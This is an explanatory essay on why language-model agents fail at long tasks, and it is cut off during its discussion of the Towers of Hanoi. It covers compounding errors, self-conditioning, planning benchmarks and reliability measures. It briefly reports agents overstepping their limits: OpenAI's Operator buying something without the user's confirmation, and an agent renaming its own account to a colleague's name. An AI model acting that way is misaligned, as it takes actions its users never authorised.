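# Reasoning or Reliable Action: What Limits Language-Model Agents

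## What an agent does, and where it can fail

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast body of text to continue any text it receives. On its own, it only produces text. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next action. Companies use agents to write and fix software, answer customers, search the web and buy things.

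Agents can do hard tasks, but they also fail at tasks that look well within their abilities. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the models know what to do but make mistakes while doing it. Others attribute the same failures to missing reasoning, and still others blame poor judgment or the fact that a model does not learn on the job the way a new employee does.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness, which some engineers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It supplies instructions, tools, memory and checks, passes the model's requests to other programs, and runs the model in a loop without a human operator.

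### Booking a flight

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) explain their terms using an agent that books flights. Suppose a traveler wants to fly from Boston to Denver on Friday, land before six in the evening, check one bag and pay as little as possible without a long layover. A plan like the one they suggest would be to check the times, baggage allowance and airline reviews for each flight, apply any discounts or reward points, and then choose by cost and travel time.

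The harness gives the model the traveler's request, the airline's rules and a list of tools for searching flights, looking up the traveler's profile and making a booking. The model writes a call to the search tool. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's context, which is all the text the model can read at that moment. The model then writes its next call, perhaps to look up the baggage allowance on the cheapest flight. The loop continues until the model books a seat and sends the traveler a confirmation. Many agents now use a thinking model, which is trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts.

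*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, that tests almost this job. Its imaginary airline has 300 flights, 500 customers and 2,000 reservations, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent cannot view the airline's database directly, but it has 13 tools, six of which change the database. It must follow a policy document and can take at most 30 actions. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the only correct final state and checks that the customer received the necessary information.

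### Where the booking can go wrong

The agent can misunderstand the situation from the start. A search may return more flights than the model can handle well, so the harness shortens the list. Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* describes a harness that keeps the first and last lines of a long output and condenses the middle. That suits a computer log, whose last lines show whether the command worked, but it could hide the best fare in a list of flights. Amazon's researchers also found that when a model thinks for too long, it starts to assume things about its surroundings that it could have checked. A booking agent might assume a fare includes a bag because such fares usually do.

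An agent can also choose the wrong plan. In one *τ-bench* task, a customer with a basic economy ticket asks to change the flight. The airline's policy forbids this, so the agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook. An agent that plans to modify the ticket fails the task, no matter how carefully it carries out that plan.

Even with a sound plan, an agent can make mistakes when carrying out a step. It may correctly call the booking tool but enter the wrong date. Sometimes the harness introduces the mistake. Amazon Science calls this the intent-execution gap. In its programming example, the model tries to edit one instance of a function, but the harness modifies several.

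Some mistakes do little harm because the agent notices them in time. The tools in *τ-bench* reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile and show the agent an error message. But they do not check how many bags the customer should pay for, which depends on membership tier and cabin. The agent has to work that out from the policy, and if it enters the wrong number, the booking still goes through.

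An agent also has to judge when to stop. One customer in the benchmark wanted wrong addresses corrected in all orders, but the agent stopped after checking one. A booking agent would make the same mistake if it bought the outbound ticket but not the return. Going too far can do more harm than stopping early. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

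Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed conversations by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model in their test, on a companion set of tasks about shop orders, which gives a rough idea of how often each kind of failure occurs. Four conversations failed because of faulty instructions for the simulated customer. Among the other 36, the agent gave a tool a wrong argument or the customer wrong information in 55% of cases, made the wrong decision in 25%, and dealt with only part of the request in 19%. These proportions are now out of date. GPT-4o completed 35% of the airline tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54% in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used a different harness. *SEATauBench* (2026) uses a newer version of the airline and shop tasks with several corrections, so some of the older failures may have been caused by errors in the benchmark.

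### Planning, execution and the word "reasoning"

One of the wrong tool-call arguments in that sample is harder to classify than it looks. A customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter. The agent correctly called the exchange tool but specified the wrong lamp.

Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying out those steps. By these definitions, the lamp case looks like an execution error. The agent planned to find a suitable lamp and exchange it, but went wrong while looking for one. Yao and colleagues, however, describe the same case as a failure to reason over a complex inventory. Both descriptions are fair, because a single step in a plan can be a problem with steps of its own. Where planning ends and execution begins therefore depends on how detailed the plan is.

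The word "reasoning" makes this worse, since many authors use it for planning and execution together. Sinha and colleagues define a reasoning task as one that requires planning the steps and then executing them. Yet they also argue that models fail on long, simple tasks because of mistakes in execution "rather than an inability to *reason*", which makes sense only if reasoning excludes execution. So two researchers can describe the same failed booking differently, one reporting that the agent cannot reason and the other that it reasons well but executes badly. Some of the dispute is about vocabulary and would disappear if everyone named the part that failed. The rest is factual, and researchers can test it by giving the agent a complete and correct plan and seeing whether it still books the wrong flight.

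In 2023 and 2024, the debate was mostly about whether language models could plan at all. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati prominently argued that they could not do so on their own. Thinking models then began to solve problems that clearly required planning, and attention shifted to why a model that starts carrying out a correct plan fails to finish it.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a model can do under good conditions, at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it does those things. An agent is capable but unreliable if, given the same request and the same list of flights, it finds the best flight on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday.

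Two measures put numbers on this. The chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries is pass@k, and the chance of succeeding in all *k* tries is pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for jobs like customer service, where every customer counts. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

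and a benchmark reports the average over its tasks. Say the agent books the right flight in six of eight trials. Its success rate on a single try is 75%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because with only two failures on record, any four trials must include a success. Its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. For a programmer who can test four candidate solutions and keep the one that works, pass@4 is the figure that matters. A traveler buys one ticket at a time and would like every one of them to be right.

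An average success rate can hide how predictably an agent fails. For example, one agent might handle every domestic trip correctly and fail on every international one, while another has a one in four chance of failing on any trip. If three quarters of the trips are domestic, both score 75%. A travel company could use the first agent immediately by sending international trips to a person. The second would be much less useful because the company couldn't tell in advance which trips it would get wrong.

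Rabanser and colleagues build on this point with ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They ask whether an agent does the same thing when it runs again under the same conditions (consistency), whether it copes when a tool times out or the traveler words the request differently (robustness), and whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong (predictability). They also measure how often an agent breaks its constraints and how much harm follows (safety), but they leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters.

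As of December 2026, the reliability of language models still lags behind their capability. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the nonprofit evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) opens by citing that proof, then tests models on questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a model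 had to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each. Kelly and colleagues deliberately collected questions that some model had already got wrong, so these figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use. But the questions involve no tools, so a clumsy harness cannot explain the inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

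### Two separate questions

People who argue about these failures are often answering different questions. One is whether the ability that is too weak is execution, planning, or something neither term covers well, such as judgment, which means choosing well what to pursue, when to stop and what counts as good when no quick check exists. The other is whether the weakness is general and appears in any kind of work, or is a collection of particular weaknesses that engineers can patch one by one. A patch fixes one kind of failure and leaves the model's general abilities unchanged.

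Either answer about how far the shortfall reaches can go with any answer about which ability is short. The booking agent could fail in all of these ways:

| What is short | The gap is general | The gap is a set of fixable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The agent enters a wrong detail now and then on any long job, whatever the tools | It stumbles over fares in foreign currencies, and a conversion tool ends the trouble |
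| Planning | It leaves out a necessary check whenever a trip is unusual | It overlooks the rule on basic economy tickets, and one more line of instructions cures it |
| Judgment | It cannot tell a good compromise from a bad one, for flights or for anything else | It buys too soon, and a compulsory question before payment prevents that |

Showing that every wrong booking was an execution slip would therefore identify only which ability is lacking. Better tools might remove the slips, or the slips might return in the next long job, since even a small error rate adds up over many steps. A successful patch is just as easy to misread. For example, a harness that requires the traveler's approval before any payment will stop unwanted purchases, but the agent will be no better at telling which purchases the traveler wants.

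## The view that models can reason and plan but slip in carrying plans out

One view is that models can usually work out what to do, but fail at long jobs because each step is another chance to make a small mistake. It starts from the observation that an agent which books a flight correctly nine times in ten will fail about two times in three on a tour that needs ten such bookings, even if the tenth is no harder than the first.

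Sinha and colleagues made the most complete case for this view in September 2025. They calculated how small errors add up over many steps. Then they gave models a complete plan for a very simple task and counted how many steps the models completed before going wrong.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent carries out each step of a task correctly with probability *p*, its step accuracy. If the steps are independent, it gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and *t* steps right with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. Its horizon length *H* is the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run has fallen to some chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p*<sup>*H*</sup> equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives

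$$H \ln p = \ln s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For three levels of step accuracy, the formula gives these horizon lengths:

| Step accuracy | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The horizon length in each row is about ten times that in the row above. When *p* is close to 1, ln *p* is close to −(1 − *p*), so the horizon length is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, and an agent with half the error rate can complete about twice as many steps.

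Tests with short questions hide this effect. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.1% adds about eight steps to the horizon at a 50% success rate. Raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% adds almost 350, though both gains look like a tenth of a percentage point on a short test. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that scores on short tests seem to level off while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing.

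Sinha and colleagues connect this with METR's 2025 finding that the length of software tasks agents could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. (In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.) By their formula, an agent needs a step accuracy of 98.9% to reach 64 steps, 99.5% to reach 128 and 99.7% to reach 256, so each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. But METR measures tasks by the time a skilled person would need, and an hour of work has no fixed number of steps, so the formula shows only that small gains could have produced METR's trend.

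The formula is less encouraging when an agent must succeed nearly every time. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time can complete only about 10 steps with a 99% chance of success. To complete 693 steps with the same chance of success, it would have to average no more than one error in about 69,000 steps.

### LeCun's argument turned around

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who worked at New York University and Meta, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. In March 2023 he spoke in a public debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* On one of his slides, he declared that autoregressive language models were doomed. An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far.

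LeCun (2024) set out the argument in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington. At every token, the model has some probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, so the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, repeated the claim in September 2025.

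LeCun's formula is *p*<sup>*t*</sup>, with *p* = 1 − *e*. He holds the error rate fixed and lets the answer get longer, whereas Sinha and colleagues hold the success rate fixed and let the error rate fall, as it has from one generation of models to the next. Both calculations are correct. With any constant error rate above zero, a long enough task will almost certainly fail, but if engineers can keep halving the error rate, they can keep doubling the length at which failure becomes almost certain. The formula therefore doesn't justify the word "doomed" without a separate reason to think that error rates will stop falling.

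Both calculations also depend on two assumptions. The first is that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, so a model is as likely to go wrong at step 500 as at step 5, whatever happened in between. The second is that the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for the calculation, and their own experiments show that the error rate is not constant.

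Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, drops the second assumption and describes a model that can go off track but has some chance of recovering at every step. If the chance of going off track is *e* and the chance of getting back is *r*, the probability of being on track settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*). With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, that is 91%, no matter how long the task. Without recovery, the same error rate leaves less than a 1% chance of being on track after 500 steps. But the model can recover only from errors it can notice and undo, which usually includes writing a wrong line of code but not buying a nonrefundable ticket.

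A forum discussion, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, covered the same weakness. One participant pointed out that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another replied that this doesn't resolve a stronger worry, that the longer a model writes, the further its text may drift from anything in its training data. The discussion also includes a prediction that models will recover best where people correct themselves in public. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct sentences, but scientific papers rarely show the mistakes that came before the result.

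### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by removing the need to plan. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total that started at zero, and reply with only the new total. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

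The sequence of words is the plan, because it tells the model what to do next, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs. If a model fails here, it cannot be because it chose the wrong steps or lacked a fact.

The first round used two families of openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

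Larger models lasted longer, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking as size increased. This is surprising because people often attribute larger models' advantage to the extra knowledge they can store, which this task doesn't require. Sinha and colleagues don't claim that the trend is a general law, since they had only three or four sizes in each family.

The experimenters also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when models were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. So the hard part was keeping the total up to date while doing something else, even though each operation was easy by itself.

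### How errors lead to more errors

If the model had the same small chance of error on every turn, its accuracy per turn would stay constant, and only the chance of a flawless run would fall as the run got longer. To check this, Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the runs went on.

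Two explanations were plausible. Models often do worse as their context gets longer, whatever it contains. Or the models might be responding to their own earlier mistakes. These are hard to tell apart in an ordinary run because a longer history also contains more errors.

The experimenters separated the effect of context length from the effect of the model's earlier errors. They replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what fraction would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier replies are correct, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the context. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of wrong replies rises, length cannot explain the further drop, because the history has the same number of turns in every case.

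Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than on the first turn even with a correct history, and it fell further with each increase in the share of errors in that history. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

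Greater size nearly removed the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns, but did not remove self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still did worse when it contained errors.

Self-conditioning is different from carrying a wrong number forward. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave the small model Qwen3-8B a 400-step bookkeeping task that included adding one to a counter at each step. The model made no counting errors in 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of its earlier replies so that the counter was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still ten too high when Serval checked about 20 steps later. Each addition could be correct, so Sinha and colleagues' measure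 of turn accuracy would show no new error.

Serval's result therefore supports the assumption that models do not correct themselves, at least for a small model that does not think before it answers. It also shows that the contents of a step matter a lot. Adding one to a number is so easy that the counter never failed on its own, but it failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step.

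A model can also become less likely to change a wrong answer the longer it has kept it. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports on 18 models that answered questions about videos over several turns. The models changed a wrong answer on the next turn 61.5% of the time after one wrong turn, 44.4% after two in a row, and 23.5% after four or more. Some of this decline comes from selection, since harder questions produce longer runs of wrong answers. The running-sum experiment avoids this problem by rewriting the histories, so it is stronger evidence that a model's earlier errors cause later ones.

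### What thinking changes

The models in these first experiments had to answer without thinking first. Sinha and colleagues repeated the rewritten-history test with thinking switched on in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of errors in the earlier answers, even when every one was wrong.

They offer two possible reasons. Thinking models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, and this may weaken the habit of continuing a text in the same manner. The harness also deleted the model's reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped it approach each turn afresh. The experimenters read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

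Asking an ordinary model to work step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma3 models that wrote out their work still made more mistakes when their history contained more errors. Telling models to check their previous total before continuing gave mixed results, because the checks used up the context and sometimes contained arithmetic errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but that is safe only when earlier turns contain nothing important.

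Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single reply. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a whole list of words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not handle more than six words, while its thinking counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, handled more than 100. The table shows the results for four leading models of 2025, with the constant step accuracy that would produce each result under the formula above.

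| Model | Steps in one reply at an 80% success rate | Equivalent step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the per-step accuracies that correspond to those run lengths differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, so a short test would show little difference between the two models.

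In principle, a model could add the numbers in this test in parallel instead of one after another, so a long list need not require a long chain of steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore ran a version in which models multiplied small grids of numbers, which is harder to do in parallel. The pattern was similar. Models could not multiply even two grids without written reasoning, but they did much better with it.

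### Newer models and longer chains

Most newer evidence comes from other tasks, so it can show whether the pattern persists but not how far the latest models would get with the running sum.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a procedure that turns a piece of text into a 32-character code. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy four large numbers from one call to the next, where one wrong digit would make the final code wrong.

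On the provider where the model worked best, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes (62%) were correct. Accuracy of 99% per step would give a success rate of only 14%. But another 71 runs on the same provider never produced a code, and nearly half of those stopped within the first 24 calls. Some were development runs that the researchers had abandoned, so the success rate over all serious attempts lies between 20% and 62%.

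Pai and Xian's runs also complicate the finding about thinking. Success collapsed when the harness removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, although the same removal did no harm in the running-sum experiment. Moving the reasoning into the model's visible replies did not help, so missing information alone cannot explain the collapse. The model may rely on its reasoning appearing where it did in training.

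Some of the mistakes also followed a pattern that independent slips would not produce. In seven long runs, the model skipped the same eight rounds of the procedure, and it did this in none of the successful runs.

Much newer models also score lower as chains get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event leads to the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra without a coding harness scored about a fifth as high on 13-step chains as on short ones. Claude Fable 5.1 declined by a similar amount in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, and dropped sharply at around five steps without it. GPT-6 Astra declined least in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI. The results show that length is still a problem, but they don't establish that execution is the cause, because the tasks require the model to design the scene as well as write the code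 for it.

### Whether the cure counts as reasoning

If thinking before each step prevents execution errors, those errors may have come from a lack of reasoning. Whether they did depends on what the thinking does.

Thinking may just provide working space. A person who can add well will still make mistakes in a long sum without paper, but that doesn't mean they can't reason about addition. Some of the running-sum results fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B often broke the rules by writing out the sum in the space reserved for its answer, as in "39 + 51 = 90". The thinking models also did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they apparently did not succeed by finding and correcting old mistakes.

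On other tasks, thinking helps partly because it lets a model catch its own errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models with ordinary ones on six sets of questions. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, the thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often. When neither showed a failure, both were right 96% to 99% of the time. Most people would call it reasoning to notice that an argument has gone wrong and find a better one. On one set of logic questions, however, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher.

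The running-sum experiment shows that models can fail when they have no plan to choose and no facts to recall. But it leaves open whether carrying out a plan requires reasoning, since updating the total may require some, as may finding the right lamp in *τ-bench*.

Other experiments test whether the remaining errors look like slips. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave thinking models the optimal strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. They asked for each move in a fresh request that showed only the current position, so neither a long context nor earlier mistakes could interfere. Most moves were almost always correct, but in the larger versions of the puzzle, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 failed on a few moves more than half the time.

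When a model gets the same move wrong on most attempts, even when given the right strategy, it seems unable to make that move reliably, and "slip" is a poor word for the error. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so the difficulty does not come from the puzzle alone. The models ran at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have prevented some of these errors.

GPT-5.2 also showed a favorable kind of self-conditioning. When it predicted eight moves in a row and got the first right, the rest tended to be right too. Part of this may be a selection effect, since a correct first move can indicate a position the model predicts well anyway. But the pattern suggests that thinking models can still depend on their own earlier output within a single reply, even if their answers from previous turns no longer lead them into errors.

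Long reasoning can go wrong as well. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied puzzles in which a model has to rearrange items into a target order through a series of permitted moves. They model the error rate at step *d* as

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L},$$

where ε<sub>0</sub> is the error rate at the start, and γ/*L* is how much it rises with each step. Their estimate of that rise is about a tenth of a percentage point. Over *m* steps the increases add up to a term that grows with the square of *m*, so the chance of success falls faster than *p*<sup>*t*</sup> would predict.

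Across the 12 models Guo and colleagues tested, accuracy without tools fell to 50% on puzzles whose shortest solution took between 19 and 31 moves. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 78% at 10 moves and 34% at 30. Guo and colleagues attribute this decline to how models keep track of information over long stretches of text. But their puzzles do not isolate execution, because the model has to find the moves as well as apply them. GPT-4o is also an old model that does not reason before answering.

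### From running sums to real work

Sinha and colleagues write that doing well at their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. A real agent chooses among many possible actions, some harder than others, and several different plans may be correct. Their measure of success also doesn't account for a model that notices and repairs a mistake. They describe their results as observations about current models and say that further training might change those results.

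To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic settings, the researchers read another group's annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products. These estimates depend on how the researchers interpreted the annotations, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it has no better idea rather than because of its history.

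Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a more careful way to look for such effects. Suppose a coding agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time when it starts each one from a clean copy of the program. Compounding alone predicts that it will complete all four 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, of the time. If it does, length has added no new difficulty, but if it succeeds only 10% of the time, compounding doesn't explain all the failures. They call the logarithm of predicted over actual success the horizon residual, which in the 10% case is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4.

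In real coding work, agents' failures seem to involve more than success rates compounding over many steps. On ChainSWE, a benchmark that Peng and colleagues discuss, agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Both figures are averages per bug, so the drop does not come from multiplying success rates. Almost half of the later failures, 318 of 663, were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code.

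That is good evidence that the agents had abilities they failed to use in the longer job. It is weaker evidence for self-conditioning, because the agents inherited damaged code as well as a record of past mistakes, and damaged code is harder for anyone to repair. The result also doesn't show why the earlier changes were bad. An agent may have planned a good fix and mistyped it, or it may have misunderstood the bug.

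*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tested 15 leading models on 77 long computer tasks, also attributes much of the difficulty to sustaining work over time. Many runs kept making progress but never finished, and a large share of the total cost went on the final hour of tasks that the models never solved. The paper's summary describes the main challenge as "not only local reasoning", which does not rule out reasoning errors.

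Tracing failures back to where they began gives less support to the execution view. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. They used Claude to read each run in full and find the earliest error that led to the failure. Half of these errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. If every step had carried the same small risk, about half would have occurred in the first 50%.

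Most of the errors were wrong decisions or invented facts. The paper opens with an example from another set of runs, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner" without any technical mistake, sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

In 72% of the failed runs, the agents had already received evidence that contradicted the error, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, and a language model made the classifications, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Wang and colleagues also found that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough to save the run in 35 of the 95 cases. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

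## The view that failures in action show missing reasoning

An agent that has to contact Alex Turner and responds by renaming its own account "Alex Turner" has carried out its plan correctly, but the plan made no sense. Some researchers think this kind of failure is typical of language-model agents, and that poor reasoning also causes much of what looks like careless execution.

In their view, a model does well when a task resembles something in its training data. It can write a sensible plan because it was trained on many similar ones, but it hasn't worked out why the steps lead to the goal. If the task changes slightly, the plan may no longer fit, and the model won't detect the mismatch. These researchers use "reasoning" for the ability to work such things out, including how to follow a procedure in a case that nobody has demonstrated, so the term covers some of what Sinha and colleagues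 call execution.

### Planning problems in disguise

Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, argues that language models retrieve plans rather than construct them. His group's best-known test uses Blocksworld problems, in which a robot arm has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. The group gave models ordinary Blocksworld problems, then replaced the names of the actions and relations with other words and gave them the same problems again.

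The disguise leaves the solution unchanged. A conventional planning program, which searches through possible sequences of actions, does equally well on both versions because it never uses the meaning of the words. But a model that had learned to plan by reading about stacks of blocks would struggle with the disguised version. Early models failed almost completely on the disguised problems, as the retrieval theory predicts.

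Kambhampati's group made a similar argument about agents. ReAct, a popular prompting method from 2022, gives the model two solved examples in which short written thoughts alternate with actions, and the model follows the same pattern on a new task. Its inventors credited the thoughts with improving the model's decisions. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) changed the examples piece by piece to find out which parts the models were using.

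They ran most of their tests in ALFWorld, the simulated household, where an agent might have to find a spray bottle and put it on the toilet. When they replaced every thought in the examples with a generic line about taking a deep breath and working step by step, GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate hardly changed, going from 28% to 30%, though Claude Opus's fell from 57% to 30%. One version of GPT-4 succeeded 70% of the time instead of 27% when its examples contained no thoughts.

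The choice of examples mattered much more. When both examples showed a different kind of household task from the one the model had to do, every model's success rate fell below 7%. Part of that drop may have come from models not knowing the right commands, since the examples also show which commands the simulator accepts. A model that has only seen examples of putting things away doesn't know the command for heating them. But in another test, the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two objects there. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate still fell from 52% to 9%, even though the task required no new commands.

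Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models they tested were imitating the nearest example, which seems right. But none of those models was a thinking model, and thinking models do much better on disguised problems.

For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight settings from an international competition for planning programs. PlanBench, which grew out of the Arizona group's work, has Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks. The new ones had up to 477 blocks, and some needed more than 1,000 steps. The researchers gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a separate program. For the disguised version, they replaced all the names with random strings.

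| Solver | Ordinary problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu, which Corrêa and Seipp helped to write, won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. It had up to 30 minutes per problem on one processor, while the models needed far more computing power. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse in some settings. It solved 16 problems in a setting about planetary rovers, while the best planning program solved 34.

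GPT-5 still lost about a quarter of its solutions under the disguise, so the meaning of the words had been helping it. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 solutions, but its written reasoning shows that it often recognized the original problem. For example, it identified Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules alone. Its success does not seem to have depended on such recognition, because it lost only 7 of its 141 solutions in the four settings it never recognized, compared with 7 of 104 in the four it did.

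Results on PlanBench itself support the same conclusion. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's small model Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% across four problem sets, including the disguised Blocksworld. GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, and its scores varied widely between sets.

Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld with a well-known method, putting every block on the table and building the goal from there. Someone who holds the retrieval view could say this shows only that newer models have learned to retrieve strategies instead of whole plans. But people plan this way too, and a model that can apply a general method to hundreds of nameless objects has most of the ability the disguised problems were meant to detect. The claim that language models cannot plan fits GPT-4.1 quite well, but not the thinking models that followed.

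### The Towers of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that thinking models have the same weakness, but on harder problems. They used puzzles because they could make a puzzle gradually harder without changing its rules.

In the Towers of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks, 127 for seven and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out the full list of moves, and a simulator checked each one.

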